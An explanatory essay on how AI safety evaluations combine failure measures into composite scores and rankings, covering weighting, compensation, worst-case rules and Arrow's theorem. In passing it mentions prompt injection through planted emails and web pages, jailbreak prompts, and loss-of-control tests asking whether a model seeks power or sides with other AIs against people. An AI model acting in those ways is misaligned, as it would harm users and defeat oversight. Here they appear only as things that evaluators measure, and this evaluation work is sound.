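When evaluators rescale their measurements, the relative importance of two failures can depend on which models are tested. A common method sets the best model tested to 0 and the worst to 1 on each measure. Suppose bias gaps range from 0 to 10 percentage points, attack success rates range from 0 to 50%, and the two measures have equal weight. A 10-point bias gap then counts as much as a 50% attack success rate, so each point of bias counts as much as five points of attack success. If a new model with a 20-point gap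 joins the test and the range of attack success rates stays the same, each point of bias counts as much as only 2.5 points of attack success, although the weights are still equal.

| | Bias gap | Attack success rate | Score when the worst gap is 10 | Score when the worst gap is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2 points | 30% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Model D | 6 points | 15% | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Lower scores are better, so C leads before the new model is added and D leads afterwards, even though neither C nor D has changed and nobody has reconsidered how bad bias is.

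*Swing weighting* avoids this by asking about the ranges directly. The buyer imagines a product with the worst score in the test on every measure, then chooses the measure they would most like to move from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points, and the buyer rates the others against it. If cutting attack success from 50% to 0 gets 100 points and closing a 10-point bias gap gets 40, the weights are 100/140 and 40/140, or 0.71 and 0.29. If the worst gap grows to 20 points, the buyer should rate that swing again. If every point of bias is equally bad, the swing now gets 80 points, and the weights become 0.56 and 0.44. One point of bias is still worth two points of hijacking, and D is still ahead of C.

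The method makes the buyer's judgements consistent but not necessarily right, because somebody still has to decide whether closing the gap is worth 40 or 90.

### Rates that builders did not mean to set

Builders of an index sometimes deny that it implies any rate of exchange between its components. The best-known dispute over this concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme uses to rank countries by life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2010 the programme switched from averaging the three scores to taking the cube root of their product, so that a strong result on one would make up less fully for a weak result on another.

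Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new rule had also greatly reduced the implicit weight on long life in poor countries compared with rich ones, and that most users would not realise it. The three components look equally important in the formula, but under this rule the index depends on the percentage change in each score. In a country with a life-expectancy score of 0.6 and an income score of 0.2, a fall of about 0.01 in the income score cancels a rise of 0.03, or 5%, in the life-expectancy score. In a rich country with 0.9 on both, it takes a fall of about 0.03 to cancel the same rise, so the same gain in longevity is worth about three times as much on the income scale.

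Francisco Rodriguez, defending the index, argued that such trade-offs are not relevant to it and that calculating them is even "incorrect". Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodriguez had also faulted the old index for assuming constant trade-offs, a criticism that makes sense only if trade-offs matter.

Ravallion's argument seems stronger. An index that can rank a country with longer lives above one with higher incomes implies a rate of exchange between years of life and income, whatever its builders intended. Rodriguez could fairly reply that describing countries is different from advising them to give up years of life for income. But that defence doesn't work for a score that people use to choose between models. A company that buys model A because of its average accepts four extra chances in a hundred of one harm, or whatever increase the ratings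 represent, in return for less of another.

### Stated weights and actual influence

Readers usually take a weight to show how important a component is. Paruolo and colleagues tested that assumption on six published indices. They measured each component's influence by how much the variation in final scores would shrink, on average, if that component were held constant.

They give the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If publication scores have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and all three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the final scores and each of the others for 11%. The dean could correct this by rescaling all three scores to the same variance. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, their effects on the final score reinforce each other, and publications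 have only about a third as much influence as teaching.

The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and income a weight of 33%. Across 142 countries, though, holding enrolment constant would have reduced the variation in scores by 81%, and holding income constant by 84%. The four components were so closely correlated that each ranked the countries in much the same way, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two of the five parts had equal weights, but one accounted for about two thirds of the variation and the other for less than a tenth, because some parts were negatively correlated.

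Changing the weights often can't fix this. The researchers tried it on five indices, and for four of them, matching the stated importance would have required at least one negative weight, which would lower a country's score when it did better on something good.

Low influence on the ranking can be appropriate. If every model on the market leaks equally little, leakage should not affect the choice between them, however terrible a leak would be. The formula still trades one failure against another at the rate its builders chose. But the finding does mean that a weight of 20% is not proof that a failure type decides a fifth of the ranking.

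Counting the same failure twice is harder to justify. Suppose the evaluator of models A and B replaces the hijacking test with two, one using planted emails and the other planted web pages, and each model gets the same rating on both. With five equally weighted tests, A averages (1 + 1 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 5, or 2.6, and B averages 2.4. B takes the lead because hijacking's share of the score has risen from a quarter to two fifths, passing the one-third point where the ranking changes, though the evaluator may have wanted only a more thorough test.

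A real composite has the same feature. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, Pal (2026) tested twelve models on harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The composite combines four measures: the jailbreaks' attack success rate (ASR), the increase over the plain requests, the share of confused replies, and the gap between two kinds of harmful content. The first two have a correlation of 0.996 across the models, so the composite, as Pal writes, "counts ASR twice".

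Double counting does little harm here. For the models whose four inputs Pal reports, dropping the increase would move the composite by only about one point out of 100, because the remaining measures mostly give similar results. Pal also labels the score descriptive only. Double counting matters most when the repeated measure differs from the rest, as hijacking does for model A.

### What a test of 81 models found inside one safety score

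If all AI failures had a single underlying cause, a model good at avoiding one would be good at avoiding them all, and almost any weights would produce the same ranking, much as they did in the 2009 HDI. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for such a common factor in models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, which was a promising place to find one.

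The researchers used data from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages results from five sets of test questions. Four of the sets seem to measure refusal. In three of those four, almost every model passed almost every question (the average pass rates were between 92% and 94%), so they could barely separate the models. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. The researchers analysed 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench questions. Two AI judges had scored each answer, and it counted as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

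The method, *item response theory*, comes from educational testing. It estimates each question's difficulty, how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and each model's hidden ability. The researchers fitted several versions to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the other 20%, repeating this with five different splits. They measured the errors by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. Lower values are better.

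| Statistical model | Log-loss on unseen answers |
|---|---|
| One ability, basic version | 0.470 |
| One ability, best version | 0.322 |
| Three abilities, by type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, by subject of the harm | 0.255 |

The comparison between 0.470 and 0.258 exaggerates the difference, since even a simpler one-ability version reached 0.330. The fairer comparison is with 0.322, and the three-ability version still did better in all five splits. The three abilities correspond to direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on scenarios but only 0.451 with ability on copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training.

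Much of the effect therefore comes from the copyright questions. Without them, two abilities predicted better than one by only 0.278 to 0.293, a consistent but modest gain. The researchers claim that one ability is too few for these models and this scoring, but they don't claim to know how many there are. The 81 models were a convenience sample, many of them related, and another method of judging the answers might give a different result.

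The single score also affected comparisons between developers. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, the two groups still performed differently on 13 questions. When they matched the models separately on each of the three abilities, the groups differed on only one. Part of the apparent difference between companies may therefore come from combining different behaviours into one number. But Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that matching on narrower abilities can also hide real differences.

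Averaging HarmBench results can still be useful even if the failures have no common cause, just as the price of a basket of groceries is useful even though bread and soap are unrelated. But the weights matter, and in a plain average the number of questions in each category sets them. HarmBench has 100 questions on copyright and 56 on chemical and biological harm, so a model that fails every copyright question loses nearly twice as many marks as one that fails every chemical and biological question. Few people would choose those weights if asked.

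### Three quarters votes, one quarter incidents

Earlier editions of OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models relied on practitioners' judgement. For the August 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms; 6,639 of the incidents had enough detail to classify. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter.

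| Risk on the list | Practitioners' vote | Incident record | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (includes hijacking) | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure (data leakage) | Close agreement with incidents | Close agreement with the vote | 2 |
| Excessive agency (unauthorised action) | Clear agreement with incidents | Clear agreement with the vote | 3 |
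| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |

The project's leaders favoured the vote because the list is meant to express a consensus, and because they thought one noisy year of data should not overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They wanted to let incidents move a risk by a tier when the gap was wide, but not rewrite the list.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP believes prompt injection ranks low in the incident record because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible and a good reason not to rank risks by raw counts. But it could excuse almost any ranking, because people could attribute a low count to good defences and still treat a high count as evidence of danger. A fairer test would compare incidents at well-defended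 and poorly defended companies. The explanation also doesn't help with misinformation, because Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) argues that teams underestimate it even though it happens often.

The effect of the three-quarters weight also depends on the scale of the numbers being combined. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection, which came first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. A risk that came second on both would have scored 2 and taken first place. If disclosure was that risk, OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, such as vote shares and incident frequencies, and the spread of those numbers would affect the result as much as the weights do.

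The list has no entry devoted to bias. A risk missing from the list effectively has a weight of zero, whatever the split between votes and incidents.

### The case for equal weights

Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) gives the strongest evidence for not worrying about weights. It reviews studies that compared experts' predictions, based on several pieces of information, with those of simple formulas. In one study, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology students had a correlation of 0.19 with their teachers' later ratings. An equally weighted sum of each student's test scores, undergraduate grades and college quality had a correlation of 0.48 with the teachers' ratings.

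Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing which information matters but bad at combining it. They change their standards from one case to the next, whereas a formula applies the same weights every time. The exact weights often make little difference, since formulas with random weights also did well as long as each item counted in the right direction.

This strengthens the argument for using a published formula instead of a committee's instinct, and suggests that evaluators could waste a lot of effort refining weights. Companies that choose between AI models using a plain average might well do better than those that decide by instinct in a meeting.

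But Dawes needed an outcome to show that equal weights worked, and he had one in the ratings the students later received. Nobody measures "overall harm", so the average for model A can't be checked in the same way. When the question is how much bias equals how much leakage, calling equal weights accurate has no clear meaning.

The result also depends on how the parts of the score relate to each other. AI failures all count in the same direction, since more leakage, for example, is never better. But weights become unimportant only when the parts also tend to rank candidates similarly, as grades and test scores often do. Model A is better than Model B on three failure types but worse on hijacking, so the choice between a weight of 0.25 and one of 0.40 decides which model wins.

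An insurer that covered AI failures at several hundred companies could run something like Dawes's test. It would record each model's four ratings before deployment, add up the claims over the following years, and check whether weighting the ratings equally had predicted those claims better than its underwriters had. The claims would still leave out much of the harm from bias, because rejected applicants seldom learn that a model treated them unfairly.

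## Compensation: when a good result may offset a bad one

When an evaluator averages failure ratings, a good result on one failure type offsets a bad result on another, whatever the weights, as long as they are all above zero. Such a rule is *compensatory*. Under a *non-compensatory* rule, good results elsewhere cannot offset a bad enough result. Some rules fall in between, allowing offsetting but making it harder as the bad result gets worse.

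Examiners also have to choose whether a good result may offset a bad one. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* contrasts compensatory scoring, where students pass or fail on their total, with conjunctive scoring, where they must pass every part. A dental student who writes excellent papers but can't safely extract a tooth might pass under compensatory scoring but would fail under conjunctive scoring.

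### Four rules applied to models A and B

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the four ratings together and takes the fourth root of the product. A worst-value rule uses only the worst rating. A pass-or-fail gate sets a limit for each failure type and rejects a model that exceeds any limit.

| Rule | Model A (1, 1, 5, 1) | Model B (2, 2, 3, 2) | Safer model |
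|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.00 | 2.25 | A |
| Geometric mean | 1.50 | 2.21 | A |
| Worst rating | 5 | 3 | B |
| Gate: no rating above 3 | Fails | Passes | B |

The gate's limit of 3 is arbitrary. Both models fail if the limit is 2, and both pass if there is no limit on hijacking, which might suit the firm that only summarises its own archive. A gate also doesn't rank the models that pass it, so a buyer needs another way to choose between them.

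Many people who build composite scores use the geometric mean as a compromise between the arithmetic mean and the worst result alone. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make long videos, gives an example with scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, as do scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05, but the geometric means are 0.600 for the first set and 0.335 for the second.

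Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, use a geometric mean because they regard all four parts of their score as necessary. If three parts score 0.9 and the fourth scores 0, the arithmetic mean is still about 0.68, but the geometric mean is 0.

They also derive the rule from a few conditions. The score must change smoothly, never fall when a part improves, drop to 0 when any part does, and reach 1 when every part does. A 1% change in a given part must also always have the same percentage effect on the score. This last condition largely determines the form of the rule, and it is a strong assumption, because it means that improving a part from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the score by the same percentage as improving it from 0.5 to 1.

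The geometric mean still allows compensation, because a proportional gain on one measure can fully offset a proportional loss on another. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) therefore calls it only "partially non-compensatory".

### The geometric mean depends on the direction of the scale

Model A has the more uneven ratings, so a rule that penalises imbalance should count against it. But on the risk ratings, the geometric mean puts A further ahead of B than the arithmetic mean does. If the evaluator converts them to safety ratings by subtracting each from 6, so that 5 is best and 1 is worst, the geometric mean ranks B ahead of A.

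| | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of risk ratings (lower is better) | 2.00 | 2.25 | A |
| Arithmetic mean of safety ratings (higher is better) | 4.00 | 3.75 | A |
| Geometric mean of risk ratings (lower is better) | 1.50 | 2.21 | A |
| Geometric mean of safety ratings (higher is better) | 3.34 | 3.72 | B |

The reversal happens because the geometric mean responds to ratios. On the risk ratings, B is twice as bad as A on three failure types, while A is only 1.67 times as bad as B on hijacking. On the safety ratings, A is only 1.25 times as good as B on those three types, while B is three times as good as A on hijacking. The geometric mean is always most sensitive to low numbers, which are bad results on a safety scale but good results on a risk scale.

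The ranking also depends on where the reversed scale places zero. If the evaluator subtracts the risk ratings from 10 instead of 6, A's safety ratings are 9, 9, 5 and 9, and B's are 8, 8, 7 and 8. The geometric means are then 7.77 for A and 7.74 for B, so A leads again.

Some researchers guard against a good result offsetting a bad one. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) combines its measures with a harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more heavily than the geometric mean does. One measure is the percentage of harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, so the paper first subtracts it from 100 so that higher is better on every measure.

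An evaluator who wants to keep the risk ratings can use a mean that is most sensitive to high ratings. The root mean square, for example, squares the ratings, averages them and takes the square root. It gives A 2.65 and B 2.29, so B ranks as safer. The evaluator can also choose another power *p*, raise each rating to it, average the results and take the *p*th root. A power of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as *p* grows very large the result approaches the worst rating. A ranks as safer when *p* is below about 1.4, and B ranks as safer when it is above.

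*A new class of composite indicators* (2022) places the worst-value rule at the end of this range. The rule takes the maximum when high numbers are bad, or the minimum when high numbers are good, which penalises imbalance as much as possible. The ratings don't show which power is right, so choosing one means deciding how much compensation to allow.

Zeros cause another difficulty, because a single 0 makes the whole geometric mean 0. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use AI models, rescales each measure so that the worst organisation gets 0, then replaces zeros with one billionth. An organisation that is worst on one of the three measures and perfect on the other two would score 0.001. With a replacement value of 0.01, it would score 0.22. The replacement value hardly affects other organisations' scores, but it largely determines how heavily the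 rule penalises those at the bottom.

The same paper sensibly suggests comparing how the two means rank organisations. If the rankings differ, at least one organisation's good average depends on offsetting a weak result. For AI failures, this check works only if higher scores are better on every scale. On the risk ratings, both means favour A, so the check detects no problem.

Offsetting has the greatest effect when models that do well on one test tend to do badly on another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.56 between models' abilities on two safety benchmarks, AHB and TruthfulQA, and warns that averaging such tests cancels part of the signal. Reversing one score made the paper's composite scores more coherent. This is appropriate if the score was backwards to begin with, but if high scores are good on both tests, it would reward failure on one of them.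 Paruolo and colleagues advise against combining components when important trade-offs between them make it hard to set target weights.

### A proof that averages can mask a critical failure

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that no choice of weights can stop a weighted average from masking a bad result with good ones. The paper concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, where dropping a minus sign is much worse than misspelling a word. The proof covers any weighted arithmetic average of two or more results, provided that each result lies between 0 (worst) and 1 (best) and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Whichever result is critical, there are two possible systems, X and Y, such that X has the higher average but is worse than Y on the critical result.

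The proof constructs the two systems:

1. Let *w* be the weight of the critical result. The other weights are positive, so *w* is less than 1.
2. Give X a 0 on the critical result and a 1 on everything else. Its average is 1 − *w*.
3. Give Y the same score, *b*, on everything, where *b* is more than 0 but less than 1 − *w*. Its average is *b*.
4. X has the higher average, although it scores 0 on the critical result and Y scores *b*.

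With four equal weights, X averages 0.75. If Y scores 0.7 on everything, X ranks higher even though it fails completely on the most important result.

The proposition shows that masking is possible, but not that it is common. A large weight *w* on the critical result limits masking, because the average can hide only a gap smaller than (1 − *w*) / *w* on that result. If the weight is 0.9, the average can hide a gap of at most about 0.11. If the weight is one half or less, it can hide almost any gap.

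Other rules have the same weakness to some degree. Under a geometric mean with four equal weights, a system that scores 0.4 on the critical result and 1 on the rest gets 0.80 and beats one that scores 0.5 throughout. Even a worst-value rule ranks a system that scores 0.5 throughout above one that scores 0.9 on the critical result and 0.3 on another. An evaluator has to compare the critical result before anything else to rule out masking entirely. Lonkar concludes, more modestly, that evaluators may use a composite to rank systems that have already met the limits on critical errors, but should not use it to decide whether systems have met them.

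The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), a weighted sum for rating agent skills, can label a skill benign even when it gets the worst rating on two of the five dimensions. A skill rated 3, the worst rating, for how easily an attacker could hijack its instructions and 0 on the other four dimensions scores 2 × 3 / 2.7, or 2.2 out of 10, which is benign. If the skill also gets a 3 for data sensitivity, which covers private keys and health records, its score rises to (6 + 4.5) / 2.7, or 3.9, which is still benign.

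The label determines whether a skill is examined further. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* sends only skills labeled suspicious or malicious to a sandbox, an isolated environment where researchers run them and watch what they do.

This problem did not arise in the paper's own test, where the method flagged all 78 skills already known to be malicious. In every category of malicious skill, ratings averaged at least 2.0 for hijacking and at least 1.8 for chaining with other skills, so a skill with one terrible rating and four zeros may be rare. But a rule that catches attacks only because bad ratings usually occur together gives little protection against an attacker who designs a skill to look harmless in all but one way.

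### The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index

The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, the dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built, shows both an average and a worst-case view of the same results. It covers 18 models and uses 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks. The questions and tasks fall into four categories of risk from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

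Public test questions may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers exclude answers to the original wording from the final score. They test each item in five other forms. Four change the wording, tone or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. The fifth puts the request in a realistic work setting, with instructions, documents and pressure to finish the task.

The average score includes all these answers and gives the realistic setting as much weight as the other four forms together. The worst-case score uses only the lowest score for each item. Switching from the average to the worst case lowers every model's score by between 14.8 and 36.6 points, and three models with nearly the same average have very different worst-case scores.

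| Model | Reworded requests | Realistic settings | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.3 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |

Llama looks the steadiest of the three judging by the first two columns alone. Its low worst-case score means it often answers one form of a request safely and another unsafely. In a simplified example, a model that fails the same 28% of items in every form has an average score and a worst-case score of 72. A model that fails each form at random 28% of the time also averages 72, but it answers all five forms of an item safely only 19% of the time.

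The worst case is closer to the danger from a determined attacker, who can keep rewording a request until one version works, while the average is more informative about a user who asks once.

The choice of view changes the scores a lot but the ranking very little. No model moves more than two places among the 18, and the top three and bottom five stay in the same order. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), a comparison of ways to prompt models on moral questions, combined its two main scores with an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean and two kinds of harmonic mean. All four gave the same top three, and no prompting method moved more than one place from its rank under the default rule. Many real rankings may depend less on this choice than the comparison of A and B suggests. But a buyer choosing between Gemma and Llama would still get a different answer from each view.

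The index's worst case is also much milder than a true worst-value rule, because the dashboard averages the lowest scores over all the items in a category. In a category with 300 equally weighted items, a model that fails one item completely and gives perfectly safe answers to the rest loses only a third of a point. The overall scores match the plain average of the four categories. Anthropic's models get 73.5 overall, a B+, with 85.7 for weapons and 59.8 for manipulation. If only the worst category counted, they would get 59.8, a C+.

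Neither view would reveal model A's weakness. The dashboard includes a hijacking test, InjecAgent, but marks it as diagnostic and leaves it out of the grades. Emmerson and colleagues explain that diagnostic tests do not reflect the risk in question. Mistral's models have the lowest overall score shown, 17.9, but score 86.0 on hijacking. Meta's score 33.9 overall and 31.5 on hijacking. The dashboard measures loss of control with a single benchmark of multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems against people. This benchmark does not test whether an agent would delete a database without permission.

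Users can also make a model's capability count towards its score. A slider sets a weight *w*, and the dashboard computes

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*,

where *s* is the safety score and *c* is the model's capability on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This is a weighted geometric mean, and subtracting capability from 100 makes high numbers good in both parts. At *w* = 0 only behaviour counts, and at *w* = 1 only lack of capability does.

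Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, and a weak model has 50 and 10. With the slider at one half, the strong model's combined score is 56.6 and the weak model's is 67.1. The weak model scores higher, despite being less safe, because its low capability offsets its lower safety score. That may be right when the risk is that a model helps someone build a weapon, since a weak model can help less. It is harder to defend for leaks, where a weak model with access to customer records can do as much damage as a strong one.

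The 21 users surveyed explored the dashboard on their own, then said whether they agreed with 13 statements. Seventeen said they could tell which view was on the screen, but only 14 said they understood how the choice of view could change the interpretation of a company's ranking. Only 12 agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one score is not enough to call an organisation safe. Agreement was lower for just one statement, with 10 users saying they understood what the score does not represent. Offering two views seems to encourage checking, since 15 said the dashboard prompted them to examine other settings.

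### Leaving safety out of the average, or reporting the spread

Rabanser and colleagues let good results offset bad ones on some measures but not others. Their overall reliability score is the plain average of three parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes, and whether its confidence matches its results. They leave safety out of the average because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

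Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations),

where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks and otherwise behaves perfectly gets 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. If its three reliability scores were each 0.80, adding safety as an equal fourth part would raise its overall score to 0.85. The catastrophic agent would look better because of its safety score.

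Leaving safety out of the average prevents this, but the safety score is itself compensatory. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks also gets 0.99. The researchers partly address this by treating safety as a hard constraint and breaking violations down by severity. On simulated customer-service tasks, newer models broke the rules less often, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

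*AURA*, the method for rating an agent's actions, keeps the average but also reports how unevenly the risk is spread. It scores each risk from 0 to 1, takes the weighted mean and multiplies it by 100. Its measure of unevenness, the concentration coefficient, is 200 times the standard deviation of the scores and also runs from 0 to 100. The method can be tried on models A and B by converting the five rating levels to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

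| | Mean risk | Concentration | Sample rule based on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25 | 87 | Low: approve automatically |
| Model B | 31 | 22 | Medium: add safeguards |

The concentration figure correctly identifies A as the model with a hidden problem. *AURA*'s guidance recommends a targeted review when the mean is low and the concentration is high. But its sample thresholds use only the mean and allow automatic approval below 30. A company that copied them would approve A without a review and put safeguards on B. The company could easily fix this by requiring a low concentration as well as a low mean before approving any model.

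Readers need the mean alongside concentration, because a model with three terrible ratings and one excellent one is just as concentrated as A. They also need the separate scores, because concentration doesn't identify the failure type responsible.

Publishing a range is another way to show the effect of compensation. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) proposes reporting an interval that covers different degrees of compensation. If the interval runs from the average rating to the worst, A's is 2 to 5 and B's is 2.25 to 3. The intervals show that A scores better than B only if good results can freely offset bad ones.

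### The case against worst-value rules

A worst-value rule gives model A a 5, the same score it gives a model with the worst rating on all four failure types. The two models are not equally safe, but their scores don't show the difference because the rule uses only the worst of the four ratings and discards the other three.

Taking the minimum also gives developers a poor incentive, because it discards every improvement outside the worst dimension. If A's developer removed every trace of bias and leakage, the score would stay at 5. *VAHBench* rejects the minimum for this reason. When hijacking is fixable, a good defence of the minimum is that the developer ought to fix hijacking first. But if nobody yet knows how to reduce it, useful work on anything else won't raise the score.

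Breaking ties by comparing the second-worst ratings, then the third-worst, partly solves this problem. It separates A from the model that fails everything, but any model whose worst rating is 4 would still rank above A, even if all four of its ratings were 4.

Measurement error is a more serious problem. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% on every test, and testers make 100 attempts on each. The worst measured rate will average 7.3% with four tests and 8.6% with ten, because more tests give more chances of an unlucky result. A developer who commissions extra tests will therefore tend to look worse than one who runs the minimum. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows a related effect in measures of bias. Comparing many groups of people tends to show larger gaps than comparing few, even when the true differences are the same. Slides from the *Artificial Intelligence/Operations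 Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) list the largest deviation among the measures that noise pushes upwards.

Evaluators can correct for some of this if they know how noisy each test is. But *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) points out that a standard method for calculating a composite's margin of error fails when two or more components tie for the worst value. The method relies on how much the composite changes when each component changes slightly, and that amount has no single value at a tie.

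Under a worst-value rule, a faulty test can also determine the score. Shukla and colleagues reject the minimum partly because one badly calibrated component could dominate the result. The EuroSafeAI index is somewhat exposed to this problem. When a human checked 96 of its altered requests against the originals, only 83% still tested the same harm, and for manipulation only 67% did. Averaging reduces the effect of a faulty version, but the worst-case view may depend on that version alone.

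Keeping only the highest of the five ratings would be riskier still for agent skills, because the ratings come from an AI judge and one mistaken 3 would make a harmless skill look dangerous. When the researchers swapped judges, the share of skills flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%, and the median SARS score fell from 5.4 with one judge to 0 with another.

Pass-or-fail gates are also vulnerable to chance. If a model has a 5% chance of failing each of four independent gates through bad luck alone, it has a 19% chance of failing at least one. The study of dental exams notes that compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable than requiring a pass in every part, although healthcare educators often favour the stricter rule.

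A dangerous model can also pass by chance. If testers see no failures in *n* independent attempts, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After 100 clean attempts, that limit is about 3%. Lonkar calculates that lowering it to below one in a thousand takes about 2,995 clean attempts, and more if the attempts resemble one another. The paper therefore compares each gate with the upper limit of the failure rate instead of the measured rate. This makes it harder for a dangerous model to pass by luck, but a safe model can fail because it hasn't been tested enough.

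## Combining rankings: what Arrow's theorem does and does not rule out

Averages and worst-value rules both assume that a rating on one test can be compared with a rating on another. Some leaderboards avoid this assumption by ranking the models on each test and combining only the rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about elections which shows that every method of combining rankings lacks at least one of five properties that seem reasonable. The theorem does not rule out a justified overall safety ranking.

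### Why some leaderboards use ranks

In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain how they chose to combine test results for a Stanford leaderboard of language models' general abilities. The tests use different metrics, such as the share of medical exam questions a model answers correctly and the similarity of a translation to a reference text. They thought it dubious to average such different measurements, even though an average would be easy to understand, so they used the *mean win rate* instead. This is the share of the other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over all the tests.

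Win rates have no units, but they still weight every test equally. They also discard the size of each win. Model A rates better than model B on bias, leakage and unauthorised action but is easier to hijack, so if these are the only two models, A's mean win rate is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. The rates would be the same whether A were only slightly easier to hijack than B or every attack on A succeeded.

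### The five conditions

Arrow's theorem concerns voters who rank candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that it also covers a single decision maker who ranks options by several criteria, so we can treat tests as the voters and models as the candidates. With at least two tests and at least three models, no rule for combining the tests' rankings meets all five of these conditions.

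| Condition | What it asks of a leaderboard | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Give an answer for every possible combination of rankings | Compare each pair of models by majority of tests, but publish only if the results form a ranking |
| Ordering | Produce a ranking, with ties allowed but no cycles | Compare each pair by majority and always publish |
| Weak Pareto | If every test puts one model above another, do the same | Use a fixed ranking that ignores the tests |
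| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Order two models using only how each test orders those two | Use the mean win rate |
| Non-dictatorship | Let no single test settle the order of every pair that it separates | Rank by hijacking, and use other tests only to break ties |

Each rule in the last column meets the other four conditions, at least when there are three or more tests, so an evaluator can keep any four conditions by giving up the fifth.

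Some of Arrow's conditions are less compelling for tests than for voters. Non-dictatorship protects people from having one person's wishes imposed on them, but tests have no wishes. Wheeler's method of sorting engineering failures by severity first is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense. A company choosing an email assistant might sensibly rank the candidates by hijacking first, though a tiny difference in hijacking would then outweigh enormous differences on other tests.

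### Why the conditions conflict

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the conflict, found in HELM's results for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The paper compares models on three measures, treating shorter times and shorter answers as better. These are the results for three models on formal logic.

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
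| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Answer length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Majority comparison therefore produces a cycle with no best model.

Suppose another rule treats all measures alike and all models alike. Independence means it can compare two models using only how the measures rank those two. The measures split two to one on every pair, so the rule must treat all three pairs the same way. Following the majority on each pair produces the cycle, and following the minority produces the same cycle in reverse.

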